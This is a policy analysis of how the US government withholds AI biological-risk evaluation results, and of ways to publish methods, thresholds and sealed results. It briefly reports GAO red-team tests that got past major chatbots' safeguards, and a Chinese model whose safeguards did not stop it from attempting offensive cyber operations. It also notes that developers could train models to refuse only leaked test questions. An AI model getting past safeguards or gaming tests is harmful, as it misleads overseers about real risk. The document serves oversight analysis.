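# Oversight of nonpublic government assessments of AI biological risk

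## What governments test and what they keep back

Governments run biological evaluations, which test how much advanced AI models could help someone obtain, make or use a biological weapon. The results can influence whether a company releases a model, whether officials try to restrict it, and which safeguards the company adds to stop users from getting dangerous help, such as refusals, filters and monitoring. Officials do not publish much of what they find, so legislators, judges and the public often have to weigh claims that a model is dangerous or safe without seeing the evidence.

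According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had shut down several potential efforts by scientists to use its Claude models for research that could have led to biological weapons. This is the company's own account, and a government test is one of the few ways to learn independently what the model could have contributed.

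### What a biological evaluation measures

Testers mostly want to know a model's uplift, which is how much better a person performs with the model than with other tools, such as the internet. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) defines uplift more loosely, as the help a model provides beyond what the user already knows. A model that repeats a library textbook produces uplift under the looser definition but little under the stricter one, because the person could have found the textbook.

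FedScoop's article is about DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI built with the US government's testing center. Scale tested roughly 30 advanced models on it. They correctly answered about half of the dual-use questions, whose answers can serve harmless or harmful ends, and the best models answered about 67 percent. Scores like these measure what a model can answer. To measure how much further a novice would get with the model's help, testers need a trial in which one group of people works with the model and another works without it. A claim that a model "provides uplift" is much weaker if only a question set supports it.

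The result also depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to get a model's best performance. A model may fail a biology task because it lacks the knowledge, or because the testers gave it poor instructions, too little time or no software tools. Testers then compare its performance with a threshold, the level of capability at which a government or company treats a model as dangerous enough to need special measures. If elicitation was weak, a model that scores just below the threshold may actually be above it.

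Developers often give testers versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, because safeguards fail and testers want to know what the models can do without them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, tested safeguards covertly in spring 2026. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*, its investigators got past those of Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT and obtained usable information from each in less than 12 hours. The scenarios involved explosives and the electrical grid, so the tests don't measure how much the models could help with a biological attack. They do show why testing a model without safeguards is useful, though the results describe the worst case rather than what an ordinary user would encounter. Interpreting a finding therefore requires knowing which version was tested.

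### Who runs the tests

The main American testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's measurement-science agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it at the start of President Trump's second term. By October 2026 it had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.

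Under voluntary agreements, developers give CAISI access to models before release, and CAISI can test them again afterwards. In NIST's 5 May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the center said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

The center does this work on $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Its leadership has also been unstable. In April, a new director, a former Anthropic researcher, had been in the job only days when the White House asked him to resign. His successor, Chris Fall, left after a few months, and the head of NIST took over as acting director, as ExecutiveGov reported. In November the center still had no permanent leader. Trials with human participants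 are slow and expensive, so a center of this size probably has to borrow much of its biological expertise.

CAISI can draw on experts from other agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce, a national-security group that it convenes. Taskforce members give CAISI regular feedback, and evaluators from across government may take part in the tests. The May announcement did not name their agencies, so an outsider cannot tell from it who tested a particular model for biological risk, or whether any biologist did. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and cyber defense, has had a formal role in model testing since June 2026, but that role concerns cyber capabilities.

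Britain's testing body is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), founded in 2023. It too relies on developers to give it access voluntarily, and most of the leading developers are American. According to enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek account of reporting by Politico, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. UK AISI did not receive Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release and still had early access to some of the most capable models. British tests are the closest thing to a second opinion on American ones, and delaying them means fewer models are tested by both governments before release.

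### The events of 2026

Until the spring, CAISI published some of its assessments. NIST still lists CAISI's April evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. On 5 May the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provided for tests before release and supported testing in classified environments. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reports that on the afternoon of 11 May the link to the announcement led to an error message, and that neither the Commerce Department nor the White House immediately answered questions about it. In June a Wall Street Journal report, carried by the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, said that White House officials had told CAISI to take the announcement down while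 they completed an executive order.

The order had a difficult passage. An earlier version would have put AI models through an extended government review, and Trump scrapped it in May after a last-minute call from his adviser David Sacks, according to Mint's *Inside the White House tussle to sway Trump on AI*. The version he signed on 2 June, Executive Order 14409, relies on voluntary cooperation. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the text of the order, Trump gave a group of agencies 60 days to do two things:

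- set up a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and settle how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", a designation that the director of the NSA makes;
- design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

The classified process in the first task concerns cyber capabilities, and the order does not mention biology, so it did not make all dangerous-capability testing secret. Under a literal reading of the order, a model that was mediocre at hacking and outstanding at virology would not qualify as a covered frontier model, and the government would have to rely on CAISI's separate agreements to test it. Such a model may be rare in practice, since general-purpose models tend to improve in many subjects together.

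The Journal, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI in the week after the signing to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies implemented the order. The instruction, as reported, did not distinguish between subjects, so it also applied to assessments of biological risk. CAISI continued testing models internally and coordinating with other agencies.

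Neither the June order nor the May announcement classifies biological findings as a category, and the press accounts of the halt and the framework mention no document that does. Individual biological results may still be classified, because the May agreements support testing in classified environments and officials can classify a single report without announcing a policy. But Executive Order 14409 does not support a claim that the biological results as a whole are classified.

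The 60 days ran out on 1 August. The administration finished the framework at about that time but did not publish it, so outsiders do not know what standards the government asks companies to meet. According to CBS News, neither the administration nor the companies have to release the results of a review, or even disclose that one took place. The public learned that GPT-6 Astra had gone through the process because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, mentioned it. The nonprofit Protect Democracy is suing for the text (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). A government list of withheld records, summarized in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), includes a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated 31 July. It is unknown whether those seven pages extend the reviews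 from cyber capabilities to biology.

In the autumn the White House took a closer role in AI testing. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, leads it with three other officials, and it reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to the Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Eight days later, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Lutnick had invited both men to co-manage CAISI about six months before.

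On 8 November the Associated Press, citing two anonymous former government officials, reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared that the White House might alter or mute findings in deference to the technology industry. Others thought that the center could gain prominence and perhaps funding. The article gives no example of an altered finding. But while CAISI publishes nothing about the models it tests, outsiders would have no original to compare with an altered finding.

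The Associated Press also wrote that the center had "stopped publishing its research", which is too sweeping if it means all of the center's work. The missing publications are the government's own assessments of named models, while guidance and testing tools have continued to appear. In mid-October NIST, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, issued guidance on handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents, which TechRadar covered in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* Scale released DualChem, a testing tool, two weeks later. On 24 November the center opened NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft on measuring uplift, to public comment until 22 February.

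Legislation may yet add biology to the formal review process. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a 10 November bill that would require developers to submit powerful models to the NSA before release. The review would cover, among other things, whether a model could help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the bill went to committee in the last weeks of the outgoing Congress, and Democrats will have majorities in both chambers of the next one.

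### Four kinds of withheld finding

A withheld finding is any government test result that officials have not made public. At least four different obstacles can keep people from seeing one, and each calls for its own remedy, though officials and journalists tend to describe all such results simply as secret.

Some findings are classified, meaning an official has formally marked them secret on national-security grounds. The public can read them only if someone with the authority declassifies them. If they stay classified, the useful remedy is independent review by a person or panel with the right to see secret material, such as a member of an intelligence committee, a judge, or a group of outside experts with security clearances. The agency can also split its report into a public main text and a classified annex.

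Other findings are covered by an agreement with the company that supplied the model. Executive Order 14409 makes access under the framework subject to confidentiality, intellectual-property and nondisclosure requirements. Neither a security clearance nor declassification removes these obligations. The company can consent to release, or legislators can require disclosure. Officials can also negotiate better terms at the outset, such as the right to publish a short summary of every test.

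A third group consists of findings that an agency has not published, even though they are neither classified nor subject to a company's veto. Some of CAISI's assessments since June probably belong here, though outsiders cannot tell how many. These findings are in principle the easiest to release, because the officials who imposed the halt could lift it at any time. If they will not, an information request can at least force them to state a legal ground for withholding each document.

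Officials pass on some findings only in briefings. CAISI may tell members of the TRAINS Taskforce or a White House adviser what a test showed without completing a report, and the agencies that run the classified benchmarking can share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". An information request is of little use here because it reaches only records, and a conversation may leave none. Either a duty to write up every evaluation or testimony from people who were present would help more. Briefings also pose a risk for policy, because caveats about elicitation, sample size and model version are the details most likely to be lost when one official repeats a result to another.

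Several of these obstacles can apply to the same result. Suppose CAISI tests an unreleased model in a classified facility, under a nondisclosure agreement, and then briefs the White House. Releasing the result would require both declassification and the company's consent. An official who declines to release a finding should therefore have to state every ground that applies, since a critic who defeats only one may still not get the finding released.

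### The case for secrecy

Some of this material should stay secret. The working papers of a biological evaluation are likely to contain a good deal of hazardous information, which is true information that could help someone cause harm if it spread. The questions point to the steps where an amateur would get stuck, and experts have written out the correct answers for grading. The transcripts may show a model without safeguards explaining those steps. Publishing all this to prove that a model is dangerous would give readers some of the help that the test was meant to detect.

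GAO faced the same problem with its attack-planning tests. It published its conclusion that the plans its investigators put together were largely viable, but withheld the prompts and the methods they had used to defeat the safeguards. GAO could release the conclusion because the hazard lay in the prompts and methods. In biology, the conclusion may sometimes be harder to separate from the hazardous details, for instance when it identifies an unexpected route to a weapon.

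GAO also did not name the platforms in its detailed findings. An attacker could use a government ranking of how much models help with biological weapons to choose one. The risk is greatest with open-weight models, because the developer cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. It is smaller if the model is unreleased or the developer has since fixed the weakness, which suggests that for many models, delaying publication by some months would work as well as permanent secrecy. How much a ranking would help an attacker also depends on what they could already work out from developers' reports and public benchmarks.

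Publishing a test can also make its results unreliable. Max Fenkell, who runs policy and government relations at Scale, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, and that Scale had held back the DualChem data for this reason. A model trained on the questions can score well without the underlying ability, which in biological testing could overstate its risk. Leaked questions could also lead to the risk being understated, because a developer might train a model to refuse exactly those questions. Replacing the questions takes scarce experts a long time. These are strong reasons to withhold the questions and answers, but much weaker reasons to withhold the number of questions, the grading rules or the overall score. ExecutiveGov reported that CAISI is also working with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to evaluate a system when the parties cannot share the data, the model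 or the benchmark.

The last reason for withholding results is to protect company secrets. This reason has more force in the United States than it would under a compulsory system, because developers lend CAISI unreleased models voluntarily, sometimes with the safeguards removed, and can stop doing so. If CAISI revealed an unannounced capability or a trade secret, it might not receive the next model, and the government would then know less than before. But a company has the same incentive to call a result confidential when it is merely embarrassing, and outsiders cannot tell the difference. Mandatory review of the kind in the November bill would weaken this argument by removing much of the developers' bargaining power, though legitimate trade secrets would still need protection.

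The Journal's account of why CAISI stopped publishing includes none of these considerations. Officials tied the halt to the implementation of the executive order, and some people inside the administration took it as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over model evaluation. The halt may have had better reasons that nobody stated. But the arguments for secrecy apply to particular questions, transcripts, model names and trade secrets, and an instruction to withhold every assessment also keeps back a great deal of other material.

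## Publishing the method without the results

A government that withholds the results of a biological evaluation can still publish its method. It can describe the attacker it assumed, the kind of task it set, the people or models it compared, and the score it would have considered worrying. Little of this would help anyone build a weapon. Outside specialists could then judge whether the test could support what officials say about a model. They cannot do this for the assessments that CAISI has reportedly withheld since June.

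### From a test to a claim

Testers mostly use three types of biological evaluation. Knowledge tests score a model's answers to questions, as DualChem does for chemistry, and are cheap enough to repeat on every new model. In agent tasks, testers give the model software tools and a longer job on a computer, such as analyzing genetic data, and check what it produces. In controlled uplift trials, testers randomly assign people to work with or without the model and compare the two groups.

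None of these tests involves making a weapon, so assessors must make several choices to get from a test to a statement such as "this model makes a biological attack easier". A different choice at almost any point could reverse the statement.

Testers begin with a threat scenario, which specifies who the attacker is, what they want to make and what stands in their way. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting such tests (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000, for whom laboratory technique is a major barrier. A model could be nearly useless to that group but very useful to a trained virologist stuck on one difficult step. If officials tested the model only with novices and then announced that it posed little biological risk, they could miss the risk from people like the virologist.

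The choice of tasks can matter even more. According to METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of virology experts in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer. Those with AI models were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet, with a 95 percent confidence interval (a range that allows for chance) of 2.63 to 6.87. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had novices work in a laboratory and found that AI gave them no significant advantage in completing the work. Both teams used models of the same generation, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. Both results can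 be right, because solving a problem on a screen and keeping cells alive in a dish are different skills. But two governments that had each run a different one of these studies could have drawn opposite conclusions.

Uplift is measured against a group without AI, so testers can also change it by changing what that group is allowed to do. Hong and colleagues blocked the AI summaries in search results. Leaving them on would have given everyone some help from AI and probably reduced the measured uplift. Testers who compare each model only with its predecessor can miss what McCaslin and colleagues call "ratcheting", in which every increase looks small while the total keeps growing. Time limits can also skew comparisons with experts. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four question sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for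 each question.

A government agency that wants to keep a trial secret may admit only people with security clearances. McCaslin and colleagues point out that these people may know far more about the subject than many attackers would. If so, the participants would gain less from the model than those attackers would, and the trial would understate the risk.

In a trial, elicitation depends on the participants as well as the testers. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outscored the novices who were using them. In the laboratory trial, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failing experiment can be a good way to get advice. All participants had received only four hours of training in using AI. More practiced users might have got more out of the same models, though the participants who used AI most heavily did no better at growing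 cells.

The way a test is scored can hide a difference between models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example from o3's system card, OpenAI's public report on the model's capabilities, risks and safeguards. OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59 percent on a version of a virology test in which each question has one correct answer. When the test's designers required the models to pick out every correct answer, on a slightly different set of questions, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent.

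Someone then has to decide what score would matter. McCaslin and colleagues describe an easy multiple-choice test on which human novices score 60 percent. A model that scores lower almost certainly lacks expert laboratory knowledge, but a higher score shows only that the model needs harder tests. An official who treated a score of 60 percent as proof that a model is dangerous would be misusing the test. Testers who set the threshold after seeing the score can also choose which side of it the model falls on.

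Even when uplift is measured directly, risk may not rise in proportion to it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future repeat of the laboratory trial found that AI multiplied success by five. An official who assumed that the risk would also rise fivefold would set a much lower threshold.

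The last choice is how to word the result. Testers often have several conflicting results and must decide how much weight to give each. They must also decide how far to generalize from one model and one type of user, and how to describe a test that found no clear effect.

### One trial, two true announcements

Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory to work on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants worked alone and had to figure out which methods and materials to use. The team designed the tasks around organisms that do not cause disease. The AI models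 ran without safety filters.

Before the trial began, the team registered its main measure as the share of each group that completed three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2 percent), as did five people with only the internet (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. An official could truthfully announce that a randomized trial had found no significant effect, even though the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

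Because so few people finished, the team also ran an unplanned analysis, fitting one statistical model to the results of all five tasks. It estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. On this analysis, the probability that AI helps at all is 85.5 percent. Another official could announce, just as truthfully, that the trial had not ruled out uplift. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the group that ran the trial, reports both the lack of a statistically significant advantage on the most demanding measure and a positive trend.

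An official who wanted a more alarming headline could have quoted only the results for regular attenders and said that AI significantly improved novices' ability to grow human cells. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7 percent of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, against 62.5 percent of the internet group, a statistically significant difference (P = 0.025). Among all participants, the figures were 68.8 and 55.3 percent, and the difference just missed the usual standard of significance (P = 0.059).

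Readers would need more information to choose between these announcements. The raw counts help, because they show that the main result depends on nine people. If two more AI users had finished, their group would have had the higher rate. The trial's statistical power, its chance of detecting an effect of a given size, is more useful. Hong and colleagues calculated that, with so few people finishing, they had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. The trial would have missed a doubling nearly two times out of three, so "no significant effect" is weak evidence that AI had no effect.

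The estimate of 1.4 also needs qualifying. The team produced it after the planned analysis had failed to show a clear effect, it refers to a single typical task, and two of the five tasks behind it lie outside the core sequence. For the core sequence, the same analysis gives 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. There is other evidence that AI helped. The team monitored 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of them the completion rate was higher in the AI group. But these steps depend on one another, so the results are much weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be.

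The models of mid-2025 probably helped novices somewhat, though they are unlikely to have multiplied success at a typical task by more than about 2.6. The trial was too small to show whether they helped anyone finish, and it cannot support claims about experts or models released since. Participants did not have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, so the trial does not show that any of them could have built a virus independently. The team warns against using its results as an estimate of the worst case.

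### What a tester can safely publish

STREAM is a checklist of 28 items in six groups for reporting evaluations of this kind. It covers knowledge tests and agent tasks in chemistry and biology. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it for developers' system cards after consulting 23 experts, but a government testing body could use it with few changes.

| Group | What the tester reports | What may need restricted access |
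|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance (3 items) | The capability and the attack scenario; the scores that would show that the capability is present or absent; a sample question and answer | Names of pathogens and technical steps in the sample |
| Test construction and grading (9) | The number of questions; the answer format and scoring rules; who wrote and checked the answer key. For human graders: their qualifications, procedure and level of agreement. For an AI grader: the model, its instructions and whether anyone checked its marks | Hazardous passages in the grading rubric |
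| Elicitation (3) | The exact version of the model; which safeguards were active; the prompts, tools and computing limits | Techniques for defeating safeguards |
| Performance (3) | Average or best scores; the margin of uncertainty and number of runs; results under other test conditions | The scores, when the finding itself is hazardous |
| Comparison (5) | For a human comparison: who took part, how they scored, and their time, tools and incentives. Otherwise: why there is none, and what the tester used instead | Usually nothing beyond the participants' identities |
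| Interpretation (5) | The conclusion and the evidence for it; what results would have changed it; a forecast of near-term performance; how long staff had to consider the results before release; any disagreements | Sensitive details of a disagreement |

An agency that published only its method could complete most of this table, but it could not satisfy the items on performance or fully explain its conclusion. McCaslin and colleagues do not think outsiders can properly scrutinize an evaluation unless the report satisfies all 28 items. They do allow the tester to leave out a sensitive detail if it shares that detail with an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which then publishes a statement about what it saw. This works when the tester is a company, but a government institute cannot vouch for its own work. It would need another body to review the details and publish the statement,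 perhaps UK AISI or a cleared panel.

A tester can satisfy every item of STREAM with a badly designed test, because the standard covers only the quality of the reporting. It also leaves out controlled uplift trials, for which the STREAM paper gives preliminary advice and points to the reporting rules that medical researchers use. Developers' reporting has gaps even for simpler tests. Reed and colleagues, who also helped write STREAM, applied it to three system cards published in spring 2025, before the standard existed. None of the three contained a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete statement of what evidence would have changed the conclusion.

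An association of AI developers has sorted similar information according to who should see it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* has three tiers:

- Anyone may see the research question, the field of biology, the general method, the type of participants, the models tested, example tasks, the method of analysis, the main findings and the study's limitations. For tests that use public question sets, the full methods and results also belong here.
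- Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers, may see complete threat scenarios, detailed methods, the detailed analysis of results, and how testers enhanced the model's abilities.
- Only those who need to act on the information, such as the developer or a responsible agency, may see specific weaknesses in a model, the data used to train it for biology, and private question sets.

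Eight of the 18 items can move between tiers depending on the test results. For instance, testers would normally name the model, but not if naming it would point attackers to an unfixed weakness.

The two schemes disagree about how much to publish on elicitation. McCaslin and colleagues want a public account with as much detail as is safe. The Frontier Model Forum would share most of this only within trusted networks, though it acknowledges that many experts would make it public. It suggests a compromise that would suit a government well, which is to publish the number of hours testers spent and the general techniques they used, such as giving the model tools, but withhold the detailed methods.

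The Frontier Model Forum also says that the detailed methods of uplift trials should be shared only within trusted networks or kept private. That looks too cautious as a general rule. Hong and colleagues, with funding from the Forum, published their success criteria, analysis plan and code. They could do so because their trial used harmless stand-ins for dangerous organisms, and a government could design its trials the same way.

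Some experts the Forum consulted think that a tester should disclose more when it claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability, since there is less to hide and outsiders need to be able to check the claim. By that reasoning, a government that declares a model safe to release has little excuse for disclosing nothing. But the same reasoning might lead officials to publish only an overall risk level when a test finds danger. They would use such a finding to justify restricting a model, so details of the method would be most valuable in those cases.

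### Partial, delayed and sealed results

At a minimum, a government could publish its definitions and thresholds. Londoño (2026) argues for this in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*. Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, he accepts that officials should hide details that could help an attacker, but says they can do so with "specific, targeted restrictions". He sees no justification for hiding what counts as a "covered model" or the evaluators' criteria. The framework he criticizes grew out of an order about cyber capabilities, but his argument applies equally well to biology. For the American government, this form of disclosure is still only a proposal, but some developers already practice it. Anthropic, for example, publishes a threshold for each of its tests, according to Reed and colleagues.

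Publishing definitions would let companies see which rules apply to them and let specialists point out a badly chosen threshold before officials rely on it. It would not meet all of Londoño's objections, because he also asks how people will know that a model has no serious flaw, and no definition can establish that.

Aggregated results reveal more, and Scale already publishes them for DualChem. An average protects individual questions and can protect the names of models, but it can also hide a dangerous model. If 29 models out of 30 are harmless and one is dangerous, the average will look reassuring. An average over questions can likewise hide a single dangerous answer, which may be enough to help an attacker. This is why McCaslin and colleagues expect that testers will usually want to report the best score as well as the mean.

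An agency could also publish a range or a category in place of an exact score. Developers already announce categories. Anthropic, for example, put Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections partly because of a trial of how much the model helped novices, as Zhang and colleagues recount. Neither STREAM nor the Forum's tiers include the option of publishing scores as ranges. The agency would have to choose its ranges with the threshold in mind. If the threshold is 50 percent, a range of 40 to 60 doesn't show whether the score reached it, while a range of 50 to 70 does and still hides the exact figure.

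Delayed publication suits findings that become less dangerous over time. The Frontier Model Forum proposes that testers could share a specific weakness more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months. A delayed result comes too late to influence the decision about the model, but it lets people check whether officials described the result honestly. Officials who expect that check have a reason to be careful. The agency should set the publication date when it finishes the test, because otherwise it can keep postponing an embarrassing release.

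Some researchers already register their protocols in advance. Hong and colleagues registered the main measure of their laboratory trial before the participants started work, and the full analysis plan before anyone analyzing the data knew who had been in which group. Registration did not prevent changes. After the trial, but before learning who was in which group, they cut the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original figure, because they had given participants too little DNA to produce the original amount. They also replaced their planned significance test with one better suited to small numbers. Both changes look reasonable, and readers can judge them because the team disclosed them. An agency that wanted to keep its protocol confidential could register it with a credible outside body, which McCaslin and colleagues accept as an alternative to public registration.

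The most elaborate option is a cryptographic commitment, which seals a result so that nobody can alter it later without being caught. When the test ends, the agency saves its report as a file, adds a long random number, and runs the file through a hash function, a standard procedure that turns any file into a short string of characters. Changing a single digit in the file produces a completely different string, and in practice nobody can work back from the string to the file. The agency publishes the string and keeps the file secret. If it later releases the file or shows it to a judge, the recipient can repeat the procedure and check that the strings match. Without the random number, outsiders could try every plausible result until one matched, which would be easy if the file contained only a few figures. The agency could also seal each part of the report separately and later reveal the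 scores without the questions.

A matching string would prove that nobody had changed the report since the agency published the string. It would not prove that the report was accurate or force the agency to reveal it. A dishonest agency could also publish strings for several versions and later reveal only the convenient one. To prevent this, the agency would have to announce each test before starting it and publish exactly one string per test.

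This seems to be only an idea so far for the results of biological evaluations. The nearest thing in use is how Hong and colleagues assigned people to groups. An independent statistician used random numbers from a public service, the NIST Randomness Beacon, and the team had registered in advance which times it would take the numbers from, so nobody could repeat the draw until it produced a favorable split. This protects the assignment of participants but doesn't seal the results. It does show that testers can build such checks into a real trial.

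### Limits and objections

If the researchers had published only their plan for the laboratory trial, a statistician would probably have approved of it. The team expected 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to complete the core tasks, and a trial of about 150 people has a 90 percent chance of detecting a difference that large. Outside forecasters also expected far more people to finish than actually did. Only the results showed how easily the trial could miss a real effect. Readers therefore need to know at least how often people succeeded without AI, even if they only want to judge the method. An agency could usually publish that figure safely because it doesn't measure what any model can do.

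A reader also cannot tell from a protocol whether the testers followed it. On the second day of the laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues relaxed the standard for moving on from the first task because few participants were meeting it. Testers working in secret could make a similar change, or test an earlier version of the model than the one they named, and nobody outside would know. Only someone with access to the records could confirm that they did what they said.

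Most importantly, the same protocol can produce an alarming result or a reassuring one. An official who describes a careful test and then says "the results concern us" gives people reason to respect the testers but no evidence of what they found. A well-designed method may even lend credibility to a conclusion that the data do not support. People who still disagree after reading the method may agree once they see the results. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they learned the trial's results, although they also saw one another's forecasts, which may explain part of the change.

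Officials might object that publishing a method can be dangerous. A complete threat scenario lists the obstacles an attacker faces and may indicate which are easiest to overcome. An account of how testers got past a model's safeguards is close to instructions for doing so. Officials might also worry that a developer could game a published method, as it could game leaked questions, or aim just below a published threshold.

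These are good reasons to restrict the full scenario and the details of elicitation, but they apply much less to definitions and criteria. An agency can say that it tests whether a model helps people without laboratory training to grow and assemble a virus, and that a doubling of their success rate would concern it, without naming a pathogen or a technique. If a developer responds by making its model worse at such work, the threshold has served its purpose. If the developer has only taught the model to fail one kind of question, testers can change the questions and keep the criterion. It is harder to stop developers from aiming just below the threshold, but keeping the threshold from the public does not stop them either if the agency tells them what it is.

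The laboratory trial is a useful guide to how much detail is safe to publish. Hong and colleagues published their criteria for success, down to the required cell survival rate and virus concentration. An advisory board that included specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security first assessed the risks and authorized publication.

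## How secret findings can drive policy that outsiders cannot contest

Publishing the method lets outsiders judge whether a test was sound, but an official can still justify a policy with a result that outsiders have never seen. Outsiders are in the weakest position when one office chooses the test, sets the threshold and decides what to release. Even if its staff are honest, that office then holds all the information others would need to check its claim.

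Officials could cite a biological evaluation to justify restricting a model, buying vaccines against a weapon it might help someone make, or leaving the model alone. Secrecy can hide an error for longer when the evaluation understates the risk than when it overstates it. A company whose model is restricted knows about the decision and has a reason to fight it. If officials wrongly leave a model alone, there is no order to challenge, and the mistake may go unnoticed until someone misuses the model.

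### Choosing what to release

Officials can mislead people with true statements by disclosing only some of their test results. Suppose an office gives a harmless model ten independent tests, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is about 40 percent. If officials describe only a test that raised a false alarm, listeners will think the model is more dangerous than it is. Officials who want to avoid a fight with a developer can also make a dangerous model seem safer than it is by describing the nine tests it passed and leaving out the one it failed.

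Outsiders could allow for selective release of results if they knew how many tests the testing office had run. They could even learn something from silence, since officials who want to reassure people will normally release a reassuring result. But because the existence of a review can itself be secret, silence may mean only that nobody tested the model.

CAISI's output since June may already be lopsided, because the known exceptions to the halt on its assessments concern Chinese models. NIST lists a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, after officials had reportedly told the center to stop. In August Representative Khanna (2026) cited a preliminary evaluation by CAISI and UK AISI of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The testers found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. The pattern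 may have an innocent explanation, since CAISI can download an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2 without signing a nondisclosure agreement. But if officials publish the flaws they find in Chinese models and withhold what they find in American ones, the public gets a distorted comparison, whether or not anyone intended it.

### What an announcement is worth: an illustration

The numbers here are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any official claim. Suppose outsiders start by thinking that there is a 20 percent chance that a model gives serious uplift. They expect officials to announce danger in 90 percent of the cases where it does, and in 30 percent of the cases where it does not. The 30 percent includes honest mistakes, such as a badly chosen threshold, as well as exaggeration. Now suppose that someone independent examines each finding before officials announce it, and that this cuts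 the 30 percent to 5 percent. With 1,000 such models, the results would be:

| | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that officials announce as dangerous | 180 of 200 | 180 of 200 |
| Harmless models that officials announce as dangerous | 240 of 800 | 40 of 800 |
| Chance that an announced model really is dangerous | 180 of 420, or about 43% | 180 of 220, or about 82% |

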